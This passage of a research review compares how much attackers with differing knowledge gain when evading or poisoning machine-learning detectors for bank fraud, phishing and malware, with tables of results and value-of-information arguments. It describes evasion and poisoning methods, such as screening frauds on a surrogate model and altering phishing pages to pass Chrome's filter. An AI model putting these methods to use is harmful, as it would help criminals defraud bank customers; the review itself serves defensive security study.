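2. It picks random legitimate payments and turns them into artificial frauds. Each keeps its amount and time but gets a new recipient and new connection details.
3. It recomputes the aggregated features and runs the artificial frauds through the model.
4. It keeps only those that the model accepts, puts them in the training data in place of the originals, labels them as frauds and trains the model again.

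However well the attacker imitates a customer's usual amounts and times, the payment still goes to a new recipient and, in this simulation, comes from the attacker's own device. The detector learns from the artificial frauds to treat that combination as a sign of fraud. Some of these frauds target the same customer several times, to imitate an attacker who comes back.

With the defence in place, the average takings were as follows.

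| Detector | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €1,330 | €0 | €102,420 |
| Random forest | €3,836 | €14,000 | €89,213 |
| SVM | €24,991 | €36,023 | €246,774 |
| Active learning | €49,463 | €25,364 | €206,770 |
| Logistic regression | €62,960 | €87,184 | €294,690 |
| Neural network | €113,868 | €97,193 | €326,453 |
| Average of all six | €42,741 | €43,294 | €211,053 |

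The black-box and gray-box attackers both lost 77% of their takings, and the feature list was again worth almost nothing on average. The white-box attacker lost 59%. The defence roughly halved his advantage over the black-box attacker, from about 330,000 euros to 168,000, and an attacker deciding how much to pay for a copy of the detector would care about this difference. The ratio of their takings rose from 2.8 to 4.9 because the black-box attacker lost a larger share.

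The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud. If that fraud gets through, the detector still struggles to catch later ones, and in some tests the amount stolen each week grew faster than without the defence. Active learning benefited least. Against it, the black-box attacker using the conservative strategy stole 61,491 euros with the defence and 46,622 without, although with so few victims the increase may be due to chance.

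The white-box results also don't show what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker in these tests knows about the defence and has a copy of the retrained model but still prepares his frauds the same way as before. The artificial frauds are also based on an attacker who doesn't adapt. The researchers suggest testing the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

The defence increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate payments would flag between about 5,700 and 9,100 with the defence. The researchers had ruled out any setting that more than doubled the false alarms. A bank that can check only 1% of its payments, as the 2020 study assumed, couldn't have reviewed all the alarms these detectors raised even before the defence. It would have to raise the threshold, and the experiments don't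 show how well the defence would work then.

### A black-box attacker with fewer features

Two master's theses from the Politecnico di Milano repeated the attack with changes. The first, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, gave the attacker control over more details of each payment, including the connection details, which the defence above relies on. The surrogate combined 20 boosted-tree models. Ventura tested the attack on eight detectors, using 15 victims, most of them customers who normally pay recipients in Italy. The results below are for this group.

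Here the black-box attacker's surrogate used only 50 features, while the bank's detectors used about 80 each. He assumed that the bank retrained every week, so against detectors that did, his main disadvantage was the features he lacked. The gray-box attacker took more than he did from each of these eight detectors under both main strategies, and 45% more in total under the standard one. This supports the view that the feature list added so little in the 2023 study because the black-box attacker already had most of it.

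For detectors that retrained every two weeks, however, the gray-box attacker took more than the black-box attacker in only five of 16 comparisons. Ventura notes that the black-box attacker, who still worked to a weekly schedule, was faster but also more conspicuous. The random forest, for example, caught him on 27% of the accounts and the gray-box attacker on 9%. His wrong guess about the schedule seems to have increased both his takings and his risk of being caught.

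Weekly retraining also favoured the white-box attacker far more than in the 2023 study. He took 68 million euros across the eight detectors when they were retrained weekly and 16 million when they were retrained every two weeks. He attacked again after each update, so more frequent updates gave him more rounds to raise the sums. Like the 2023 study, this one had no control to measure how much of the growth came from poisoning.

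In one case, the black-box attacker took more than the white-box attacker, but the two used different strategies. When the detector was CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, the black-box attacker took 114,075 euros from customers with foreign recipients and the white-box attacker took 84,006. Ventura presents this as a black-box attack beating the best possible case. Under the white-box attacker's strategy, however, the black-box attacker took only 31,821 euros. The detection rates for this group come in steps of 25%, which suggests that it had just four victims.

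### Attacks that use the features differently

*AdvBench*, the second thesis, written by Biarese in the academic year 2022–23, compared nine attacks on five detectors that retrained every two weeks. It included a version of the attack from the 2023 study. With that version, the gray-box attacker took 9% less money in total than the black-box attacker, and took more in only four of 15 comparisons. The white-box attacker took about 1.5 times as much as the black-box attacker overall, but took less from the random forest under two of the three strategies.

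The detectors ranked in almost the reverse order of the 2023 study. The random forest lost between 3.0 and 3.8 million euros to the black-box attacker, and the neural network lost between 0.14 and 0.22 million. Both studies used payments from the same bank, but Biarese selected his models with a measure that penalizes false alarms more heavily. A random forest that raises fewer alarms is easier to get past. A bank can't conclude from either study that one type of model is safer without looking at how the researchers tuned the models.

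Five of the nine attacks, including the one from the 2023 study, use only the surrogate's output, such as its verdict or score. The other four are gradient attacks. When the attacker has full knowledge, these can't run against the random forest or XGBoost, whose scores change in steps, so a fair comparison has to leave those two detectors out. The table shows the average takings from the neural network, logistic regression and the SVM.

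| Type of attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the surrogate's output | €0.48m | €0.45m | €1.64m |
| Uses the surrogate's gradient | €0.10m | €0.32m | €1.46m |

Gradient attacks were far weaker than the others at the black-box level, but nearly matched them when the attacker had full knowledge. Biarese attributes the black-box weakness to the surrogate. Gradient attacks needed a neural network as their surrogate, and this one raised more than ten times as many false alarms as the XGBoost surrogate that the other attacks used, so it rejected many frauds that the bank's detector would have accepted.

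The feature list did not help the first group of attackers, but it tripled what the second group stole. A plausible reason is that a gradient calculated for the wrong features is a poor guide to the bank's detector, while an attacker who only screens finished payments can do well with any surrogate that ranks them in roughly the right order.

The gray-box attacker also filtered his payments less strictly. He discarded those to which his surrogate gave a fraud score above 0.425, while the black-box attacker's cutoff was 0.35. The looser cutoff alone could have raised the gray-box attacker's takings. But it should also have caused a larger share of his payments to fail, and a smaller share did. Under the medium strategy, the four gradient attacks had evasion rates against logistic regression of 67% to 92% at the black-box level and 96% to 99% at the gray-box level, so at least part of the gain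 probably came from knowing the features.

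## Whether phishing, malware and other detectors show the same pattern

In Biarese's tests on bank transfers, knowing the feature list tripled the money stolen by gradient attacks but didn't help attackers who only screened finished payments. Research on phishing filters, malware detectors and other classifiers gives similarly mixed results. In some cases attackers with partial knowledge do almost as well as those who know everything, and in others they nearly always fail. Most of these studies report the share of attacks that succeed, and none reports how much money was stolen.

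### A phishing filter on the user's own computer

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to collect passwords or payment details. Google's Chrome browser has a filter for such pages that runs on the user's computer, where anyone can reverse-engineer it. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked this filter with three levels of knowledge about it.

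The filter is a logistic regression with 2,130 weighted rules. A rule applies when a page has certain features, such as a password field. The filter scores each page from 0 to 1 and treats any page that scores 0.5 or more as phishing. Google hid the 995 features by storing them as hashes, codes that nobody can directly turn back into words. Lei and colleagues still identified 878 of them in about 12 hours by hashing text and addresses from real websites and looking for matches.

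In this study, the white-box attacker knows the filter's rules and weights. The gray-box attacker knows only the rules, because Google retrains the filter daily, which changes the weights. The black-box attacker knows neither. All three can test a page as often as they like and see its score each time, and they change its code without changing how it looks or works. The attacks started from 305 phishing pages, the only ones out of 3,000 that the filter had caught. The averages in the table combine the published figures for pages with different starting scores.

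| Attacker | Pages that got past Google's filter | Features changed per page | Altered pages that also got past TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 305 of 305 | 1.3 | 0 of 32 |
| Gray-box | 305 of 305 | 6.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Black-box | 305 of 305 | About 5, but far more work on seven pages | 26 of 32 |

Every attacker succeeded on every page, so the success rate doesn't show how much the extra knowledge helped. Knowing the weights did save effort, since the white-box attacker usually needed only one or two changes. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) reports that an earlier attack on the same filter, by researchers who had extracted its features, needed an average of three to five. The black-box attacker had to add between 543 and 1,032 elements to each of his seven hardest pages before they got through. This was practical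 because he could run as many tests as he needed on his own computer, which a fraudster can't do with a bank's detector.

The last column of the table gives the results of testing the altered pages on TrafficLight, a filter from the security company BitDefender whose workings the researchers didn't know. TrafficLight had caught only 32 of the original 305 pages, so they tested the altered versions of those 32. The order of the attackers reversed, with the black-box attacker now doing better than the white-box attacker. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attacker had made a few small changes specific to Google's filter, while the black-box attacker had made more changes that didn't depend on it.

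None of the three attackers knew anything about TrafficLight, so knowing more about the target can't explain why the white-box attacker did worse. He knew a different filter in detail and stopped as soon as that filter accepted a page. A former bank employee who prepares frauds on his old copy of the bank's detector could make the same mistake after the bank has retrained its detector.

### PDF malware and a surrogate trained on 100 files

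Some of the early evidence that partial knowledge is enough to evade a detector comes from malware hidden in PDF files. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) compares two attackers who both know the features and the type of classifier. One also has the trained parameters. The other trains a surrogate model on 100 files, a fifth as many as the classifier was trained on, and labels them with the classifier's verdicts. Using the true labels gave similar results.

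The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but difficult to remove without damaging the file, so the attackers could only raise the counts. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attackers added up to 50 keywords. An attacker with full knowledge almost always needed only 5 to 10 additions to get past a linear support vector machine. The attacker with the surrogate model succeeded only slightly less often, though the paper shows the results as curves and gives no exact figure for the gap.

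A linear classifier is easy to imitate because each keyword has one fixed weight. The attacker only has to find the keywords whose weights help him most, and 100 files were apparently enough to find them.

Neural networks were harder to evade, even for the attacker who knew everything. Far from the boundary between the two classes, a network's score hardly changes, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow, and many of the attacks stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then changed the attack so that it also moved the altered file towards known legitimate files. With this change, both attackers did much better against neural networks but worse against the linear classifier. Against the networks, choosing the right method mattered more than knowing the parameters.

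According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, an attacker may do better to prepare files on a surrogate with a smoother score and then test them on the real target. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, treats an attack with perfect knowledge as an upper bound on the damage. This holds only if an attacker with perfect knowledge can also use a smoother surrogate.

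*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes an attack on PDFrate, a detector already running online. Šrndić and Laskov altered real files without knowing the trained model, and noted that outsiders can learn a good deal about a deployed classifier from various sources. They categorized attackers by their knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier. Suciu and colleagues later objected that this scheme measures each kind of knowledge only coarsely and leaves out which features the attacker can change.

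### What each missing piece cost the attacker

Suciu and colleagues ran three experiments, removing one kind of attacker knowledge or control at a time. In the evasion experiment, the attacker alters the pixels of a handwritten digit until a neural network reads it as a different digit. In the two poisoning experiments, the attacker gets altered but correctly labelled examples into the training data so that the model later misclassifies a particular photograph or Android app. The attacker uses only poisoning attacks that have worked on his own surrogate model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the real model.

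| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Control over some features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

The Android detector was a linear support vector machine, like the one that Biggio and colleagues had easily evaded with a surrogate, but their attacker knew every feature. In this experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 12% when he knew 60% of the features, and to 3% when he knew 20%. Missing training data or the wrong algorithm lowered his success rate much less.

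In the evasion experiment, every kind of missing knowledge greatly reduced the attacker's success. An attacker who lacked only 30% of the training data succeeded 18% of the time instead of 80%. Without the full data he had to train his own network, so he also lacked the exact parameters, and that probably hurt him most. Tests on his own network wouldn't have revealed the problem. Attackers who couldn't see the outer pixels of the images succeeded in 67% to 86% of attempts on their surrogate networks, but in at most 7% against the real one. A fraudster whose surrogate was equally misleading would lose most of his accounts before he found out.

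Attackers who poisoned photographs gained little from knowing more. Suciu and colleagues point out that standard network designs are freely available, which helps an attacker build a surrogate that resembles the target. They also write that success "may not be monotonic in terms of knowledge levels", meaning that an attacker who knows more may succeed less often. Their evidence is that an attacker with 70% of the training data would have succeeded 76% of the time if he had launched every attack, compared with 74% for an attacker with all the data. With 100 attacks each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

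The attackers in the bottom row have full knowledge but can change only some of the features. In the evasion experiment, an attacker who could alter 62% of the image did as well as one who could alter all of it. His success rate fell to 34% when he could alter 41% of the image, and to 4% when he could alter 18%. Suciu and colleagues saw an equally sharp drop when they poisoned a model that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. With full knowledge, the attacker succeeded 63% of the time in one version of the attack, but only 5% of the time in another that let him influence fewer features.

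### Phishing attackers sorted by what they can change

Some later work on phishing focuses more on what attackers can control than on what they know. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) complained that researchers rarely consider what an attack costs, and that many alter a detector's features directly instead of changing a real page. They proposed describing attackers by their capabilities, which the project's website (SpacePhish, 2022) presents as an alternative to the usual white-box and black-box labels. *Multi-SpacePhish*, by Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, extended the work.

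*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each change an attacker could make to a phishing site's features. The researchers trained four types of model, including logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, on 11,055 websites with 30 features each, then searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get each phishing site accepted as legitimate. All four models distinguished phishing from legitimate sites almost perfectly in ordinary tests, and all had a median evasion cost of 2 units. More than 80% of the lowest-cost successful evasions relied on the same three low-cost features.

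If that holds for deployed filters, an attacker would gain little from learning which of the four models he faced, because the same few changes would work on all of them. He would gain much more from knowing which features are influential and easy to change. The researchers used the models themselves to calculate how much effort evasion would take, so they didn't test whether an attacker without that access would find the right three features.

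### Bayesian models and the attack that never worked

A Bayesian model keeps many possible sets of parameters, weighted by how well they fit the data, rather than just one. It predicts a probability distribution, whose spread shows how uncertain the prediction is. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested two kinds of attack on such models. One shifts a single number, such as the mean of the prediction, to a chosen value. The other tries to give the entire distribution a chosen shape.

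The main test of partial knowledge used a small neural network that rates wine using 11 chemical measurements. A simulated winery reported slightly false measurements to raise the wine's expected market value from about 1.4 to exactly 3. The table shows how far each attacker ended up from this target under a fixed limit on the size of the changes.

| What the attacker knows | Typical distance from the target |
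|---|---|
| Everything | Close to 0 |
| Everything except the network's design | Close to 0 |
| The 7 most predictive measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

The winery started about 1.6 from its target. The attacker who knew the seven most predictive measurements closed nearly three quarters of that distance, while the one who knew the seven least predictive closed only around 15%. Arce and colleagues still describe the weaker attack as "reasonably effective" and call the loss from partial knowledge modest. When the goal was to reshape the whole distribution, the attacker with the seven most predictive measurements did slightly better than the attacker with full knowledge, as long as the changes were small.

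In a simpler experiment, one gray-box attack failed completely. The target was a linear regression with two inputs, and the attacker knew neither its training data nor its prior, the assumptions about the parameters that a Bayesian model starts from. He had other data from the same source and used a different prior. For an input *x*, the model's prediction has

mean = *x*ᵀμ

variance = *x*ᵀΛ⁻¹*x* + σ²

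where μ holds the estimated coefficients, Λ summarizes the prior and the training inputs, and σ² is random noise that no attacker can influence.

To shift the mean, the attacker moved *x* in the direction of μ. Two datasets from the same source give similar estimates of μ, so with small changes he did about as well as an attacker with full knowledge. He fell behind at about the point where the changes were large enough for the fully informed attacker to hit the target exactly. He then tried to quadruple the variance without moving the mean. Arce and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind, however large the changes they allowed, and they take this as a sign that secrecy can protect a model.

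They don't explain the failure, but the formula suggests a reason. The attacker can increase the variance only through Λ, which depends on the particular inputs in the training data. That term is usually tiny with a large dataset, so Arce and colleagues had used only ten observations when they demonstrated the attack with full knowledge. Another ten observations from the same source can give a quite different Λ, and an attacker who relies on them may push *x* in the wrong direction. The result shows that an attack can fail entirely when the attacker lacks the training data. But the conditions are far from those in payment fraud, where a bank's detector trains on hundreds of thousands of payments and a fraudster wants a lower score, not a wider distribution.

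### What separates the small gaps from the large ones

When partial knowledge was nearly enough, the attacker's surrogate usually included the features that most affected the target's decisions. The PDF attackers knew all of them. The winery lost nothing by not knowing the network's design, but achieved very little with the wrong seven measurements. The Android attacker also lost more from missing features than from a wrong algorithm. This fits the 2023 Milan study, where the feature list was little help to a black-box attacker who already had most of the bank's features. Photographs were an exception, perhaps because the hidden pixels were at the edges and contained little that the visible ones didn't.

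An attacker also needs control over enough features, and knowledge doesn't make up for a lack of it. In the Android experiment, knowledge and control seem to have had independent effects. Having a tenth of the training data instead of all of it cut the attacker's success rate by about half, both when he could change any feature (from 50% to 27%) and when he could change only about 40% of them (from 32% to 16%). The phishing attackers could rewrite most of a page's code and check the score after each change, so they needed no inside knowledge to succeed. Bank fraudsters have far less control than that, so the perfect success rates against Google's filter are a poor guide to payments.

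Attacks with little margin for error suffer most from an imperfect surrogate. Suppose a detector blocks payments that score above τ, and the surrogate's score is never off by more than δ. Any payment the surrogate scores below τ − δ will then pass. If the attacker can find payments with low enough scores, they can make up for both a poor surrogate and an unknown threshold. Biggio and colleagues made a similar point in their PDF study, where they noted that the defender can stop an altered file that only just crosses the boundary if they move the threshold slightly. The white-box phishing attacker left no such margin, and all 32 of his pages failed against TrafficLight.

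The winery had to hit an exact value, so overshooting was as bad as falling short. A fraudster can't overshoot in this sense, because any score below the threshold is good enough.

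## Whether more knowledge can leave an attacker with less money

In the Milan experiments, attackers who knew more about a detector sometimes stole less from it. This is surprising because an attacker can ignore what he has learned, keep to his old plan and take as much as he would have taken anyway. Decision theorists have proved a theorem based on this argument, but it depends on several premises. When a better-informed attacker takes less, at least one of those premises must have failed, and we can identify which in most of the published cases.

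### Why free knowledge cannot lower the best expected profit

Suppose a bank runs one of two detectors, and an attacker can attempt only one fraud. The lenient detector, used with probability 0.6, passes a fraud of 10,000 euros, but the strict one blocks it. Both pass a fraud of 2,000 euros.

| Plan | Lenient detector (60%) | Strict detector (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always submit the larger fraud | €10,000 | €0 | €6,000 |
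| Always submit the smaller fraud | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Choose according to the detector | €10,000 | €2,000 | €6,800 |

Without information, the attacker's best plan earns 6,000 euros on average. If he knows which detector is in use, he can follow the last plan and earn 6,800. The difference of 800 euros is the value of information, which is the best expected profit with a piece of knowledge minus the best without it.

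The general proof is short. Write *s* for whatever the attacker is unsure about, *u*(*a*, *s*) for his profit from plan *a* when the truth is *s*, and *k* for the message he may receive. His best expected profit is

without the message: maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

with the message: Σₖ P(*k*) × maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *k*]

Let *a*₀ be the attacker's best plan without the message. The attacker can still use *a*₀ after any message, so the best plan given that message earns at least as much on average as *a*₀ does. The same is true averaged over all messages, where *a*₀ earns exactly what it would have earned without any. The value of information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if *a*₀ remains a best plan whatever the attacker learns. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

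The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Leonard Savage had already given a form of it in 1954, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes from the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

David Blackwell showed in papers of 1951 and 1953 that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise. For example, knowing which detector a bank uses is at least as good as a tip that is right 90% of the time, because someone who knows the detector could produce such a tip by naming the wrong one 10% of the time.

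The theorem is about average profit, so an attacker with good information can still be unlucky and make less money. If he follows the 90% tip, his expected profit is 6,240 euros, 240 more than without it. But in 6% of cases he is wrongly told that a lenient detector is strict, and he takes 2,000 euros when his old plan would have brought him 10,000.

### What the proof assumes

The argument works only under certain conditions:

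- The attacker wants as much money as possible.
- He makes the best use of what he learns.
- He keeps everything he knew before.
- The knowledge costs him nothing.
- The detector does not change because he has the knowledge.

A researcher who compares the takings of two simulated attackers also needs the difference between them to be larger than chance would produce.

### Testing the premises on the bank experiments

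In the 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues tuned the white-box attacker to avoid every detection rather than to steal the most money, so he submitted fewer frauds and in four cases took less than the black-box attacker. The other attackers in that study held back too. A blocked fraud doesn't reduce the total stolen, so an attacker who cared only about that total would have little reason to drop a payment unless it made his other payments look more suspicious. In practice he has a reason to be careful, because a detected attacker faces prosecution, which is why Carminati and colleagues call the attack perilous.

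When a blocked fraud costs the attacker money, knowing more about the detector can reduce the amount he steals and still leave him better off. In a modified version of the example, the strict detector passes 30% of the larger frauds, and the attacker loses an account worth 5,000 euros each time a fraud is blocked. He still chooses between the same two frauds.

| | Money stolen, on average | Cost of lost accounts | Net profit |
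|---|---|---|---|
| Without information: always the larger fraud | €7,200 | €1,400 | €5,800 |
| Knowing the detector: the smaller fraud if it is strict | €6,800 | €0 | €6,800 |

The knowledge raised this attacker's net profit by 1,000 euros, although he stole 400 euros less. An evaluator who recorded only the money stolen would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had cost him 400 euros.

An attacker can also lose money by trusting weak information. In the original example, a tip that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the larger fraud has the higher expected profit even after a tip that the detector is strict. If the attacker follows the tip anyway, his expected profit falls from 6,000 to 5,680 euros. The tip is worth following only if it is right more than about 86% of the time.

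A surrogate model's verdict is a tip of this kind, and the simulated attackers follow it mechanically. The theorem compares the best plans at different levels of knowledge, whereas the simulations use much the same procedure at every level with different inputs. In the 2023 study, the gray-box attacker replaced his own features with the bank's, though he could have trained a surrogate on each set and kept the better one. Paladini and colleagues also chose the attacker's type of surrogate using an accuracy measure that counts a missed fraud more than a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm, rather than by the money it would have brought in.

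Ventura's gray-box attacker often took less money than a black-box attacker who had the wrong retraining schedule. The gray-box attacker could have followed the same schedule, but the simulation had him wait for each update instead.

To gain from knowing the detector, an attacker also has to be able to act on what he knows. If the attacker in the example could submit only the larger fraud, he would take 6,000 euros on average whether or not he knew the detector. The 2020 study fixed the amount of every fraud within a scenario, so even its white-box attacker could not adjust the amounts to suit the detector. Such a restriction can reduce the value of information to zero, but not below zero.

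The premise that an attacker keeps what he already knew fails in one comparison in the 2020 study. The black-box attacker with data took less than the plain black-box attacker in eight of 18 cases. Nominally, he knows at least as much about every component of the detector. But the plain black-box attacker has a set of payments from 2012–13, and the attacker with data trains his surrogate model only on newer ones. He can't rebuild the other attacker's surrogate, so he can't fall back on that attacker's strategy, and Blackwell's condition doesn't hold.

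In Scenario 3, the attacker with data also submitted fewer frauds, which accounts for at least half of the drop against each detector. The detector's own training data should still be more useful than older records.

The attacker paid nothing for his knowledge in any of the experiments, so its price can't explain any of the drops. A real attacker would have to subtract that price from his takings. In the example, learning which detector the bank uses is worth no more than 800 euros to him. That limit doesn't rise with the number of accounts he controls, as long as the same detector guards them all and he sees what happens to each fraud. With 20 accounts and one fraud on each, an attacker who knows the detector from the start expects 136,000 euros. An attacker who doesn't know it will find out from his first fraud and expects 135,200 euros.

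Testing a fraud detector can change what the attacker is trying to learn about. Skyrms illustrates this problem with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A trial fraud is less destructive, but it enters the victim's payment history and perhaps the bank's training data.

The premise that the detector does not change requires only that the bank does not act differently because the attacker has more knowledge. The bank in the 2023 study froze accounts and retrained its detectors, but it was reacting to the payments. It would have reacted the same way to a more knowledgeable attacker who submitted the same payments, so the proof still applies. Neither study had a bank that reacted to the attacker's knowledge itself. The detectors in the 2020 study never changed during the attack, and Paladini and colleagues assume that even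 a bank using their defence does not know how much its attacker knows.

Chance is the most likely explanation for most of the drops in the 2023 study. The gray-box attacker won 11 of the 18 comparisons. If the feature list made no difference and each comparison were a fair coin toss, he would win at least that many about one time in four. The white-box attacker won all 18, which would happen by chance about once in 262,000 tries.

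The tests with the two existing defences point the same way. Together with the tests on undefended detectors, they give three average results for each of six detectors. The gray-box attacker took more in nine of these 18 comparisons and less in the other nine. He took more against the neural network all three times and less against XGBoost all three times, while results for the other four detectors were mixed. If each result were a coin toss, we would expect one or two of the six detectors to give the same result all three times. The drop against XGBoost could therefore be luck too, although it's the most plausible case of an attacker using the bank's features badly.

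The table lists the drops from all four Milan studies with the condition that most likely failed in each.

| Drop in money stolen | How often | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: white-box below black-box | 4 of 18 | The attacker's goal was to avoid detection |
| 2020: black-box with data below black-box | 8 of 18 | He did not keep the older payments, and in Scenario 3 he submitted less |
| 2020: gray-box below black-box | 1 of 15 | He submitted 3% less to a detector that stopped almost nothing |
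| 2023: gray-box below black-box | 7 of 18 | Probably chance, perhaps also poor use of the bank's features |
| Ventura, two-week retraining: gray-box below black-box | 11 of 16 | He waited for each update, which reduced his takings |
| Ventura, CatBoost: white-box below black-box | 1 case | The attackers used different strategies, apparently on four victims |
| Biarese, version of the 2023 attack: gray-box below black-box | 11 of 15 | Unclear |
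| Biarese, random forest: white-box below black-box | 2 of 3 | Unclear |

In the two unclear rows, the attacker probably used the knowledge poorly, since an attacker with an exact copy of a random forest should be able to do at least as well as one without it. Nobody has checked this by letting the better-informed attacker choose between his new plan and his old one.

### Three findings that sound alike

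"More knowledge did not help" can mean three things, each with different consequences for a bank. The attacker may have stolen less money because of the knowledge, he may already have had something equivalent, or he may have needed another piece of knowledge to use it.

If an attacker steals less because he is cautious, the bank shouldn't count on its losses staying at that level, since he can decide to take more risk at any time.

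Knowledge adds nothing when the attacker already has its equivalent. Suppose that two employees each know which detector the bank uses in the first example. Either could raise the attacker's expected profit from 6,000 to 6,800 euros by telling him. After one has done so, the other can't raise it further, although the information would still be worth as much to an attacker who lacked it. The feature list in the 2023 study was a similar case, because the black-box attacker was already using most of the same features. That result therefore doesn't show that a bank can safely publish its features.

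The opposite happens when two pieces of knowledge increase the attacker's expected take only in combination. Suppose a bank's system draws two independent random bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A fraud of 10,000 euros passes only if the attacker correctly states *a* XOR *b*, which is 0 when the bits are the same and 1 when they differ.

| *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|
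| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who knows neither bit has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. If he learns only that *a* is 0, the answer still depends on *b*, so his chance stays at 50%. The same is true if he learns only *b*. If he knows both, his chance is 100%. Learning one bit therefore adds nothing to his expected profit, but learning both adds 5,000 euros.

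Both cases fit one formula. Write *V* for the best expected profit with the knowledge in brackets. For two pieces of knowledge *p* and *q*, calculate

*V*(both) − *V*(*p*) − *V*(*q*) + *V*(neither)

With the two bits, this is 10,000 − 5,000 − 5,000 + 5,000 = 5,000 euros. A positive result means the pieces are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. With the two employees, it is 6,800 − 6,800 − 6,800 + 6,000 = −800 euros, and a negative result means one piece partly or wholly replaces the other.

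An evaluator needs all four values to calculate this. The 2020 study gives only three for the detector's features and training data, because it doesn't include an attacker who has both and nothing else. It found that either one alone adds little, but the two together could still add a lot, as the two bits do in the XOR example.

Something close to the XOR pattern did appear in the loan experiment by Cartella and colleagues. Having the model was useless until the attackers also had the right threshold. The threshold alone would have been of little use, because without the model they couldn't have calculated a score to compare with it.

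The order in which researchers vary an attacker's knowledge can also determine what they find. The 2020 study started with an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added knowledge of the features or the data, which made little difference. Suciu and colleagues started with an attacker who knew everything and took away one kind of knowledge, and the success rate fell sharply in two of their three experiments. The studies had different targets, but a single target could produce both results. In the XOR example, giving *a* to an attacker who knows nothing does not improve his chance of success, but taking *a* away from an attacker who knows everything lowers it from 100% to 50%.

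Researchers would need different experiments to tell these findings apart. If an attacker steals less after learning more, they can let him choose between his new plan and his old one and see whether the drop disappears. To find out whether he already had equivalent knowledge, they can give the same new knowledge to an attacker who has no equivalent. To find out whether two pieces of knowledge work together, they must test an attacker who has both.

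### When the bank knows what the attacker has learned

Free information can leave an attacker worse off, even one who wants only money and uses the information perfectly, if the bank finds out that the attacker has it and adapts. In a variant of the original example, the bank can pay for a full manual review, which stops every fraud but costs 6,400 euros in staff time and delayed payments. The bank must decide whether to hold the review before the attacker acts, and it chooses the option that costs it less.

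| What the attacker knows | Bank's expected loss without a review | Bank's decision | Attacker's expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which detector is in use | €6,000 | No review | €6,000 |
| Which detector is in use, without the bank's knowledge | The bank expects €6,000 but faces €6,800 | No review | €6,800 |
| Which detector is in use, and the bank is aware of it | €6,800 | Review | €0 |

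The attacker's knowledge earns him 800 euros if it stays secret, but costs him 6,000 euros if the bank knows he has it. Ignoring the knowledge would not help, because the bank's review would also stop his old plan. The bank would skip the review if it believed his promise to act as if he had learned nothing. But it has no reason to believe him, because without a review he would earn 800 euros more by breaking the promise.

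The proof fails here because it assumes that the old plan earns as much as before. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* makes the same point about competitors in general, treating them as a part of the environment that may change when someone investigates another part. Schwarz gives a case in which even irrelevant information does harm. A person has to choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put 1 dollar in the black box if she expected him to look, or 2 dollars in the white box if she expected him not to. Before he decides whether to look, he thinks both predictions equally likely. He can expect 1 dollar if he doesn't look, because he will then take the white box. He can expect only 50 cents if he looks, because he will then conclude that she foresaw it and take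 the black box.

Economists have studied how widely such effects occur. Borm (1988) compared several types of information about a chance event that one player in a two-person conflict might receive. He found that the types can rank in any order for the informed player that their definitions allow. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002), in *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, derived conditions under which public information has positive or negative value in a market with two competing firms.

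In a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, more knowledge can't lower a player's expected result. That result is the most he can guarantee himself against any opponent. After learning something he can still use all his old plans, so this guarantee never falls, even if his opponent knows what he has learned. Payment fraud isn't zero-sum, because the money the bank spends on reviews doesn't go to the attacker. If the review in the example were free, the bank would always do one, and the attacker would take nothing whether he was informed or not.

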